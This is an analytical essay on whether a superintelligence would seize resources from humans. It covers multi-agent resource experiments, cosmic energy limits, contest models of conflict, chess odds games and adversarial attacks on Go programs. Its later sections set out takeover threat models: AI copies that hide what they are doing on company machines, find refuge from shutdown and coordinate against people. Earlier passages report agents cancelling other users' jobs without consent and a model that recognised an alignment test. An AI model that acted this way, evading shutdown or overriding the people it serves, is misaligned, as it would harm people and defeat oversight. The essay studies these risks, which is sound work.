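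Some newer models still fail in this way. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of four agents that shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Across 180 runs, each group was made up of copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full, so falling below that level counted as overuse. Each group needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. When it could refill by up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round, all three models kept it at least half full. When it could refill by at most 9.17, its average level over the run was 39% to 58% below the halfway mark, depending on the model. Yet the shortfall was less than 2 kilowatt-hours a round, which the agents could have covered by each cutting night-time use by about 5%.

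Impatience explains this behavior better than greed does. A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next period relative to this one, so a patient agent has a discount factor near 1. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested agents would do with the same reserve. With a discount factor of 0.95, they would preserve it because each would need it later, but with 0.90 they would drain it about as badly as the worst of the language models did. So an agent with an insatiable goal and a long future would have looked after the reserve better than the language models did. The experiment didn't test whether the models would take more than they needed, because the rules capped each request at the agent's unmet demand.

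In other shared settings, agents take too little. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent. The comparison covered five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, normally with 20 runs per scenario for each arrangement. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent finished work worth 64% of the best possible value, while a team whose members could message each other finished work worth 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Teams also did worse in the other three settings.

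Some agents took resources from others. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. But many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted was 66% in teams of four and only 10% in teams of sixteen. In another setting, a fully booked clinic, an agent must move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. When Opus 5 agents missed an urgent deadline, it was usually because they had booked a later day instead of moving anyone.

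*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports that AI agents left free server capacity unused. Sixteen agents, each with one job to finish, chose between two servers. One server had recovered from a fault, but a delayed status report still listed it as down. In one test, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,152 decisions without being told that the server might recover, and no agent tried it.

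When Ezaki and colleagues showed agents a record of a successful request, many chose the same server. In one version, nine jobs remained, and one server had room for six and the other for two. In all 24 groups of Haiku agents that knew recovery was possible and saw the record, all nine agents chose the larger server, so they completed six jobs instead of the eight the servers could have handled. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, left some capacity unused.

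Even agents with no drive of their own to acquire resources could end up taking too much if users prefer agents that do so. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for games about shared resources, with prompts calling for either selfish or collective behaviour. They then simulated users who copied whichever agents earned the most. Larger groups ended up mostly selfish and worse off. This fits Yudkowsky's point that commercial pressure favours more ambitious AIs.

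### How much this says about premise 2

These experiments can both overstate and understate how much agents would take. A model told that it is "Agent Alpha" with a failing battery may act as such a character would in fiction. No real hospital loses power when Alpha taps the grid, and the model loses nothing when Alpha dies. A model that recognises a test may also behave unusually well. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the model recognised a test in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those the agent did not take the shortcut. In one of the 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it violated policy, "I'd fail an alignment test". But models can suspect a test without writing it down, so the true number could be much higher.

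A bigger problem is that none of these agents has a lasting goal. Most get a task from a prompt and lose it when the run ends. Masumori and Ikegami's longest runs lasted 1,000 steps, but their agents kept notes from only the last three steps. An agent has no use for a stockpile after its last turn. Cohen's argument does not apply to agents that care only about the near future, so someone who accepts premise 2 could have predicted most of the restraint in these experiments.

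The results lower confidence in premise 2, but only slightly. They are strong evidence against the idea that any capable agent will gather resources without limit, because several of the models stopped when the task was done or never took what was available, but they are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Someone who starts out giving premise 2 a 50% chance of being true of a superintelligence might think there is an 80% chance that today's short-lived agents would behave roughly as they do if the premise is true, and perhaps a 90% chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, that person's confidence should fall to about 47%. The 80 and 90 are guesses, but they should be close together, because agents with small tasks and short futures would be expected to take mostly what the task requires in either case. An agent that ran for months and kept acquiring computing power after finishing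 its work, with nothing in its instructions to encourage it, would be much stronger evidence, and it would be evidence for premise 2.

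## How limited resources are, and what would change if they were unlimited

The first of the argument's five premises, that usable resources are finite, looks the hardest to dispute. But the limit is a long way off. An agent could, in principle, get a thousand times as much energy as humanity uses today by collecting one part in 20 billion of the Sun's output, nearly all of which misses the Earth. So it matters how soon a growing agent would reach the limit, and what resources it could get before then.

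### From data centres to galaxies

Energy is the easiest resource to compare across scales, because everything an agent does uses energy. A person who eats about 2,100 kilocalories a day uses roughly 100 watts, so the bodies of eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, world energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of 19 terawatts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and networking. The astronomical figures below come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021).

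| | Power (watts) | Doublings from AI's present use | Years, if AI's use triples every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 2026 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| Human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 5 | 15 |
| World energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 9 | 29 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 23 | 72 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 54 | 169 |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 90 | 284 |
| Starlight of the reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 120 | 379 |

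The 30 gigawatts is a capacity, and actual use is somewhat lower. AI-focused data centres used an average of 18 gigawatts in 2025, based on the 155 terawatt-hours reported in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Estimates for all data centres that year range from 447 terawatt-hours (Gartner, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware*, 2026) to 788 (S&P Global, including cryptocurrency mining). These differences hardly matter here, because an error of a factor of two moves each row by one doubling.

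The pace of growth matters more. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year. At that rate, the number of doublings in the table is also the number of years. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects slower growth, with AI-focused data centres using three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. The last column extends that pace. Neither rate could continue to the bottom of the table, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and nobody could be using all its starlight within the 90 or 284 years these rates imply.

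A larger supply of resources helps little if an agent's use of them grows exponentially. If the reachable universe held a million times as much energy, the agent's energy use would need to double only 20 more times to exhaust it.

People need far more energy than their bodies use, because crops turn very little of the sunlight they receive into food. Cropland covers about 3 percent of the Earth's surface and so receives roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight. That is more than 6,000 times what human bodies use and more than 250 times the world's energy supply. An agent could therefore starve people by shading their fields, even if it left every power station alone.

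### Heat, and the expansion of space

On Earth, heat would become a problem before the sunlight ran out. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. The rate at which the planet radiates heat is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If machines add a fraction f to the heat the Earth already absorbs from the Sun, the planet's temperature must rise by a factor of about (1 + f)^¼ before it loses as much heat as it gains.

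The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and its surface averages 288 kelvin (15°C). Extra heat equal to 1 percent of that sunlight would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, and 10 percent would warm it by about 7°C. These estimates leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would increase the warming. AI's power use would have to double 15 more times to reach 1 percent, 19 times to reach 10 percent, and 23 times to match all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

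This applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth, such as nuclear power or sunlight beamed down from orbit. Solar panels on the ground mostly collect energy that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but they take up land. A large enough AI industry on the Earth's surface would therefore have to overheat people or block their sunlight. The planet's ability to shed heat is also a rival resource, because heat from one party's machines leaves less room for heat from everyone else's.

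Heat also gives an AI a reason to leave Earth, because a warm planet with an atmosphere is a poor site for an enormous computer. Ord explains that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, a rule called Landauer's principle.

Away from the Earth, the expansion of space sets the limit. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and the gaps are widening at an accelerating rate, so a beam of light makes slower and slower progress relative to the galaxies it passes. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives the distance a traveller can cover, measured on a map that keeps the galaxies at their present spacing:

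R = ∫ v / a(t) dt

Here v is the traveller's speed and a(t) is the scale of space compared with today. In the standard model of cosmology, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they doubled at that rate from now on, the integral for a beam of light would be 12 billion light years divided by the natural logarithm of 2, so the beam would never get further than 17.3 billion light years. Ord's figure is 16.5 billion, because space is currently expanding at a slightly higher percentage rate. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, fewer than 5 percent of those we can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

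A spacecraft could reach less matter than light can. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach a thousandth as much. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that probes could reach 116 million bright galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent and 4.1 billion at 99 percent.

Reaching other galaxies need not use much energy. "Eternity in Six Hours" describes a scheme in which machines take Mercury apart over 31 years, use the metal to surround the Sun with mirrors, and launch self-copying probes at every galaxy in range. If each probe's copying machinery weighs 30 grams, the launches need at most about six hours of the power the mirrors collect. If it weighs 500 tonnes, they could need up to 11,400 years of that power.

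Galaxies are steadily moving out of reach, but too slowly for this to give an agent much reason to hurry. Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion for each year of delay, so an agent could wait 50 million years before losing 1 percent. It would give up far more galaxies by insisting on two-way contact with its outposts. An agent that wants a reply from its most distant outposts can use only the galaxies within half the reachable radius, which number about 2 billion. Outposts beyond that distance could drift towards other goals, and the agent would have no way to find out and correct them.

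Starlight is a small part of the energy in the universe. Stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while dropping matter into a black hole can turn 5.7 percent of its mass into light. But about 98 percent of all matter is dark matter or thin gas between galaxies, and we have little idea how to use either. Better technology might raise the bottom row of the table a hundredfold, but that is fewer than seven doublings.

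### Three meanings of "unlimited"

Cohen contrasted our world with one of infinite resources, where the outcome would be very uncertain. There are at least three such worlds. In one, everybody can draw on an unlimited supply immediately. In another, the total is unlimited but arrives at a limited rate. In a third, unlimited resources exist elsewhere, but the Earth is the nearest supply.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume argued that rules of property would be pointless if nature gave everyone all they could want without effort, because anyone who lost a thing could immediately pick up another just as good. Air is the usual example. People need it more urgently than money, yet hardly anyone robs a neighbour for it. But Hume's argument requires resources to be immediately available as well as abundant. Two divers twenty metres underwater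 with one working tank may still fight over it, even though there is plenty of air above the surface.

To see the effect of a limited rate, suppose space is not expanding and the stars go on forever. After t years, an agent spreading at the speed of light has covered a sphere of (4/3)πt³ cubic light years. There is about one star for every 250 cubic light years near the Sun, and we can generously assume each is as bright as the Sun. Let the agent's demand start at the output of one Sun and grow by 1.7 percent a year, the growth rate of world energy supply in 2025.

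| Years | Stars within reach | Demand, in Suns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17,000 | 5 |
| 500 | 2.1 million | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 17 million | 21 million |
| 1,500 | 57 million | 96 billion |

For most of the first thousand years, the agent has far more resources than it can use. Demand catches up with supply after about 980 years, and by year 1,500 it is about 1,700 times the supply. A different growth rate would change the date, but any steady percentage growth in demand eventually overtakes a supply that grows as t³, because such a supply rises by about 3/t a year, which is 3 percent in year 100 and 0.3 percent in year 1,000.

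An agent that uses factories to build more factories can absorb resources exponentially for as long as they are close by, though its demand depends on its goals and may not grow this way. Armstrong and Sandberg describe mirrors that would grow from one square kilometre of panels to a shell around the Sun in 31 years. That is about 55 doublings, or one roughly every seven months. Reaching the next star would then take more than four years.

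A discount factor below 1 has a similar effect to growing demand, because it makes an endless supply worth a finite amount today. With a discount factor of 0.95, a supply that starts at one unit in the first year and grows as t³ forever is worth about 870,000 units delivered now. Adding the Earth's resources makes that number larger, so the agent has some reason to want them. An agent that does not discount gets an infinite total with or without the Earth, so it can't choose between the two by comparing totals.

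The real universe might be unlimited in this slow way. Ord points out that if the expansion of space stopped accelerating, there would be no finite limit on how many galaxies a traveller could reach. Measurements favour continued acceleration but are not conclusive. Even without a limit, the usable supply might be finite, because most matter may have decayed before anyone arrives to use it. And if there is any chance of a civilisation arising on a given planet, an endless universe contains infinitely many civilisations, so each would probably run into its neighbours and end up with a finite region.

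A possible exception comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed that a finite store of energy could power an infinite amount of computation if the computation ran ever more slowly as the universe cooled. Ord thinks this might just be possible if the universe's expansion stopped accelerating. An agent that wanted only to go on thinking, however slowly, could then do so forever with a finite supply of energy.

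### When the Earth is the nearest supply

Data centres already show how resources can be scarce in one place and plentiful in another. Surplus electricity in Quebec can't relieve an overloaded grid in Dublin. According to Our World in Data, data centres use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, but more than 20 percent of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

A new superintelligence would be in a similar position. Its first power stations and mines would be on Earth, however rich the rest of the universe was. If it started with AI's present 30 gigawatts and seized the rest of the world's energy supply, it would gain about nine doublings at once, which is a nine-year head start at one doubling a year. By Ord's figures, it would lose about two billionths of the reachable universe if it were delayed by nine years, a loss that would hardly matter to a patient agent. But the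 delay could matter a great deal to an agent that discounts the future, or that expects to face a rival or be switched off.

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* that there is no reason for violence between humans and AIs, because humans can live only in a thin layer of air around one small planet, while AIs will have the entire universe to expand into. Tipler expects the AIs to leave Earth for good, much as people left the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back there.

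Early in the twentieth century, British settlers took large areas of good farmland in the Kenyan part of the Rift Valley from the people who lived there. The settlers' distant ancestors had moved away from the valley, but that did not protect its inhabitants.

Tipler is right that space suits machines much better than it suits us, and heat is another reason for them to go, but an agent can expand into space and still use the Earth. It could also ruin the Earth without wanting anything on it. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance, so a complete shell of them would leave the Earth in the dark unless its builder let our sunlight through, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

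Tipler also expects humans to survive in the end by becoming "downloads", or minds running on computers. This would remove one of the best reasons for expecting peace, which is that biological humans and AIs want partly different resources. Downloaded humans would want the same electricity and chips as AIs do.

### What abundance would not settle

Even if everyone could have all the energy and matter they wanted, some things could still belong to only one party. Only one person can own the world's longest yacht, for example, however many yachts are built. Control is often exclusive in the same way. If people can switch an AI off against its will, the AI doesn't have the final say over whether it keeps running, and more energy would not change that.

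Each side might also fear what the other could do later. Unlimited resources could make this fear worse, because the other side would have them too. People with unlimited computing power could build a second superintelligence with goals hostile to the first, and the first might decide to stop them before they tried, even if it had no use for anything they owned.

Some goals are about humans themselves, such as seeing as many smiling people as possible or making everyone drink slightly more green tea. An empty galaxy wouldn't satisfy an agent with such a goal, because the resource it needs is people. Unlimited energy would remove one of the few things that might have made it give up.

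Cohen was right to be uncertain about a world of infinite resources, because even there the agent in Cohen's paper would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### Very large but finite

Hume's abundance may be out of reach, but a thousandfold increase in resources takes only ten doublings. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that growth on this scale would make sharing attractive even to competitors who disliked each other. A later essay of the same name sets out the reasoning. It is mainly about people, companies and states deciding how to divide what AI might produce, though one can try applying it to the AI itself.

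Suppose two parties split 1 unit of resources evenly, and the total then grows to 1.5. An even split now gives each party 0.75, while a party that grabs 90 percent gets 1.35. If the total grows to 1,000 instead, an even split gives each party 500, while a party that grabs 90 percent gets 900. Drexler measures the benefit on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling is worth the same.

| New total | Even split, in doublings | Taking 90 percent, in doublings | Extra gain from grabbing |
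|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 1.43 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 10.81 | 0.85 |

The extra gain from grabbing is the same in both rows, but a party risks more to get it when the total is larger. With a total of 1.5, grabbing more than doubles the benefit of an even split, but with a total of 1,000 it adds less than a tenth. If grabbing could start a war that destroys everything, it makes much less sense in the richer world.

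The argument works best when both sides can foresee the whole increase and make one decision about it. If resources grow by 50 percent at a time, it takes 17 rounds to multiply them by a thousand, and in every round the choice looks like the one in the top row. The essay acknowledges that a series of small decisions would be different, and that a desire for power over others remains a problem. It also claims that defence can be stable even when one side has far more resources than the other, but defers the argument for this. That claim would need a lot of support if the richer side were a superintelligence.

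Whether a very large total makes an agent cautious depends on how it values resources. Suppose there are a billion units, and an agent can either take half for certain or fight for all of them and get nothing if it loses. If every unit is worth the same to the agent (linear utility), a fight it has probability p of winning is worth p billion units on average, and the peaceful share is worth half a billion, so it fights whenever p is above 50 percent.

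Now suppose its utility is logarithmic, say ln(1 + x) for x units, with the 1 there so that having nothing counts as zero. It fights only if

p > ln(1 + 500,000,000) / ln(1 + 1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.967

so it wants a chance of almost 97 percent. The second half-billion adds little to the first, and losing costs the agent everything. The size of the total makes no difference to the linear agent, but it makes the logarithmic one more careful:

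| Total units | Linear agent fights above | Logarithmic agent fights above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 97% |
| 10⁷⁰ | 50% | 99.6% |

The last row uses Ord's estimate of all the energy in the reachable universe, about 10⁷⁰ joules, and counts each joule as one unit. Even with that much at stake, a logarithmic agent that was 99.9 percent sure of winning would fight. It would prefer a guaranteed half to fighting only if the total were at least about 10³⁰¹ units.

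Asking for a smaller share does much more to discourage a fight than enlarging the total. If humans wanted 1 percent of the billion units instead of half, the linear agent would fight only if its chance of winning were above 99 percent, and the logarithmic agent only if its chance were above about 99.95 percent.

Most people's utility probably flattens out as they get richer, because they have one body to feed and a few decades in which to spend the money. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips has no such limits. A larger supply of resources would not give it a more human attitude to wealth, though training might produce an agent that had one. Even that agent would keep the peace only if it had some real doubt about winning a conflict.

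## Whether greater capability brings victory

Premise 4 implies that a superintelligence would have very little doubt about winning. The matching assumption in the 2022 paper is more careful, because it covers only cases where "winning is possible" (quoted in Ismail, 2022, *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*).

No amount of skill will win some games. Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which a careful ten-year-old could draw every game against a superintelligence. A chess player with only a king left can't checkmate anyone, however skilled. But Arbital adds that a superintelligence determined to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent. A struggle over energy and land has few fixed rules, which leaves plenty of room for moves the weaker side never considered. The weaker side may also start with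 far more resources.

Ismail proves a theorem about a person and a machine that play a game repeatedly and swap sides, as chess players alternate colours. The machine cannot come out ahead if it can't perfectly predict the person, and the person can look up its strategy during play and choose the best reply. Roughly, this is because the person can always do at least as well by copying the machine. The theorem doesn't directly apply to a war with a hostile superintelligence, which would not share its plans or fight the war again with the sides swapped. But it suggests that much could depend on whether people had a similarly capable AI on their side.

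### Skill against resources

Economists often model a fight with a formula that Gordon Tullock used for lobbying. If an AI commits x units of resources to the contest and humans commit y, the AI wins with probability

p = (a·x)^r / ((a·x)^r + y^r)

Here a is the AI's effectiveness per unit of resources. With a = 100, it gets as much out of one dollar or one kilowatt-hour as people get out of a hundred. The exponent r measures how decisive an advantage is. At r = 0 each side has an even chance of winning, however much either commits. As r rises, the side with more effective strength wins more reliably.

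Suppose humans commit 1,000 times as many resources as the AI. This isn't far from the current energy ratio, since AI's 30 gigawatts are about 1/630 of the world's energy supply.

| AI's effectiveness | AI's chance if r = 1 | AI's chance if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 100 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| a = 10,000 | 90.9% | 99.9% |

An AI that is 100 times as effective as people still loses ten times out of eleven at r = 1. It becomes the likelier winner only when a is larger than the humans' lead in resources. A higher r helps whichever side is ahead. Premise 4 therefore needs the extra condition that the gap in capability is larger than the gap in resources.

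Nobody has measured *a*, and it surely varies by task. It could be enormous for finding software bugs and close to 1 for waiting for a crop to grow.

The formula treats x and y as fixed, but each side chooses how much to put in. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the economist Jack Hirshleifer modeled two sides that each divide their resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and the fight decides how they share it. He showed that the poorer side often puts a larger fraction of its resources into the fight, which narrows the gap between them.

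Suppose one side has 70 units and the other has 30, with equal effectiveness and r = 1. A unit spent on fighting shrinks the pool by the same amount whoever spends it, so both sides choose to spend the same amount, 25 units. That is 36 percent of what the richer side has and 83 percent of what the poorer side has. They then split the remaining 50 units evenly, so the poorer side loses 5 units overall and the richer side loses 45. This equalizing effect is weaker when fighting is more decisive. At r = 3, the poorer side spends all 30 of its units on fighting and gets 36 percent of the pool instead of half.

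A new AI would probably have far fewer resources than humans. Suppose it has 1 unit and humans have 1,000, with a = 100 and r = 1. If both sides commit everything, the AI has a 9 percent chance of winning. But humans maximise their expected income by committing only 232 units and using the rest for ordinary life, which raises the AI's chance to 30 percent. People who knew they were fighting for survival would presumably commit nearly everything, bringing the AI's chance back towards 9 percent, so the outcome depends heavily on how early they find out.

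### Giving a grandmaster a rook

Chess can test skill against material, because a strong program can start with pieces missing. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, to play at such odds. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the adapted programs on home computers, reports their latest results in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, and Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) gives the score against Benjamin.

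| Leela plays without | Speed | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | Blitz | Titled players, including several grandmasters | Only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, 20–14 |
| A rook | Classical | 17 players in Jerusalem | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
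| A knight | Classical | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster | Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left |

Blitz players have a few minutes for the whole game, while the Jerusalem players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Kaufman estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans, roughly the gap between a good club player and a grandmaster. Kaufman thinks that at classical speed a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 would with an extra knight. So people can make up for a lack of skill with material and time, but they have to play very well. In Jerusalem, nobody given an extra rook beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97 percent, and some players lost with scores above 90 percent.

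The head start that humans need against chess engines is also growing, so a lead that is safe against one generation of AI may be too small against the next. In November 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Fine Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) noted that no grandmaster had ever lost an official match with an extra knight at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. A year later, Kaufman wrote that the programs were easily beating grandmasters in rapid chess despite starting a rook down. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) credits a large part of the early improvement to a network trained specially for odds games, which learned to create problems for an imperfect opponent instead of assuming perfect play as a normal engine does.

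All these handicaps are small, though. By the usual point values, each player starts with 39 points of material, and a player who gives up a queen for a knight is outnumbered by 36 points to 30, a ratio of 1.2 to 1, which is far below 1,000 to 1. At more extreme odds, any beginner who has learned the checkmate with a king and queen against a lone king can beat the best program in the world.

### The hole in the Go programs

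In Go, people have beaten a far stronger player without any extra material. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

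A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and won even after giving the program nine free stones. A human professional with a nine-stone start would beat practically any person or machine. Giving KataGo more computing time did not remove the weakness, and it still lost 72 percent of games when it examined ten million positions per move.

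KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against one repaired version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to make better repairs and tested each one against a newly trained attacker. The results below are for programs that examined about 65,000 positions per move.

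| Repair | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| More training on examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attackers and defenders | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

These experiments are strong evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that a person can exploit. But people had used KataGo for years without finding this one. Wang and colleagues found it by running a copy of KataGo that did not learn between games. They could run it as often as they liked, and they used about 14 percent of the computing power that had been used to train it. A superintelligence that lost a battle to a strange trick would change its tactics, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes few resources.

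Humans might therefore be able to exploit such a weakness once, and only if they had looked for it beforehand. An AI's developers are well placed to look because they can run copies of it millions of times, but they may lose that ability once it has escaped or taken over their computers. An AI could also search for similar weaknesses in human behaviour, and people can't retrain themselves quickly.

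### Wars the weaker side won

Weaker armies have also often beaten stronger ones. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), counted 200 wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 2003 and found that the weaker side won 28.5 percent of them. That share rose from 11.8 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 51.2 percent between 1950 and 1999.

"Very unequal" means the stronger side had at least ten times the power of the weaker, with power measured as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces. Multiplying the two exaggerates the gap, because a country with 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers of its enemy counts as ten times as powerful. The contest formula, with r = 1 and equal effectiveness, gives a side outnumbered 3.2 to 1 a 24 percent chance of winning, not far from the 28.5 percent in the record.

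There are two main explanations for the upsets. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that the weaker side has more at stake. A great power can lose a small war and survive, so its public or its elites eventually lose patience and force it to withdraw. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in an earlier article with the same title, objects that strong states often behave as if their survival depended on a distant war, as Britain did in South Africa in 1899. He adds that Mack's theory can't explain why the weaker side wins more often now than it used to. Arreguín-Toft thinks strategy matters more. When both sides fight in the same way, the stronger usually wins, and when they fight in opposite ways, the weaker has the advantage. A summary of the book applies this to Afghanistan, where the Soviet Union lost after a decade and the United States won within months in 2002. The Taliban retook the country in 2021, which weakens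 the example.

One objection to using these wars as evidence is that all the sides were human. A general with ten times the troops was still about as clever as his opponent, so these wars provide evidence about gaps in resources but almost none about gaps in intelligence. The reasons weaker sides won may not apply to an AI either. Arreguín-Toft cites American defence secretary Robert McNamara's conclusion that breaking North Vietnam's will to fight would have required virtual genocide, which the United States was unwilling to commit. An AI that didn't care about people would have no such limit, and no war-weary public at home.

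The record of weaker sides winning wars is more relevant if the AI is the weaker side. At first, an AI would have fewer material resources than its human opponents, who would be distracted and divided over how much the war mattered. Many of the weaker sides that won were in that position.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky thinks humans could lose even to AIs no smarter than they are. His Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. On his assumptions, which place the first human-level AI around 2036, the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more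 computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

Several hundred million AI workers of human ability would probably not beat everyone else put together. If they are 5 to 10 percent as numerous as their opponents and equally effective, the formula with r = 1 gives them a 5 to 9 percent chance of winning. Karnofsky's argument is worrying because the copies could multiply faster than humans, whose populations take decades to double. After four or five doublings, the copies would outnumber human workers.

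Karnofsky grants that people might be able to stop the AIs early on by switching off the servers, because most of the machines would be in a few places. The AIs would therefore need somewhere safe from shutdown before they showed their intentions. Karnofsky expects they could get it, with help from human allies or by hiding what they were doing on a company's own machines.

People might also give AI systems many of the resources they need, because putting AI in charge of factories, vehicles and weapons is profitable. In the earlier example, the AI has 1 unit of resources against humanity's 1,000. If it is only ten times as effective as people, its chance of winning is 1 percent at r = 1. But if AI systems run a tenth of humanity's resources on people's behalf, and all of those systems side with the AI, it has 101 units against humanity's 900 and its chance rises to 53 percent.

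This calculation depends on all the AIs turning against people together, as Karnofsky assumes. A balance of power between many companies' AIs would protect people a great deal if the AIs did not coordinate, but Karnofsky says it would be no protection if they did. The experiments with shared token budgets showed that present AI agents coordinate badly even when they are trying to help the same group of people, but copies of a more capable system with one goal would have less to disagree about.

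### What cleverness can't speed up

Some limits apply to any agent, however intelligent. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, an agent that measures the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately can forecast only about 20 days, or ten doublings, further ahead. Markets and political crises may be just as hard to predict, which would make a plan unreliable if it depends on how thousands of people will behave over several years.

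An agent can sometimes control a system without predicting it. A pilot can't forecast the next gust of wind but can still land the aircraft by correcting for each gust as it comes. An AI with faster reactions than humans could handle surprises better than they do, even if it foresaw no more of them. Unpredictability does the most damage to plans that have to work the first time, which may well include a secret attempt to take power.

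Physical work also takes time, so an AI that thought a million times faster than people would not build things a million times faster. Suppose a weapon or a factory takes ten months to develop, with nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for materials to set or test results to arrive. An AI that thinks infinitely fast still needs the one month, so it finishes in a tenth of the time. Better thinking might reduce the number of tests, and a rich agent could run many of them at once, but some waiting would remain.

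Humans also start with control of the resources, including mines, power stations and chip factories, and for some time an AI would need their labour to keep its hardware running. It would have to end this dependence on humans without alarming anyone, or become strong enough to survive their attempts to stop it.

The most detailed study of the worst outcome, human extinction, is from RAND, an American research organisation that has long worked on nuclear strategy. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in May 2025. The RAND team considered whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate damage to the climate. They could not rule it out but concluded that it would be immensely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent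 of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. The AI would also have to want extinction, gain control of important physical systems, keep people from noticing or stopping it, and be able to maintain itself after they were gone.

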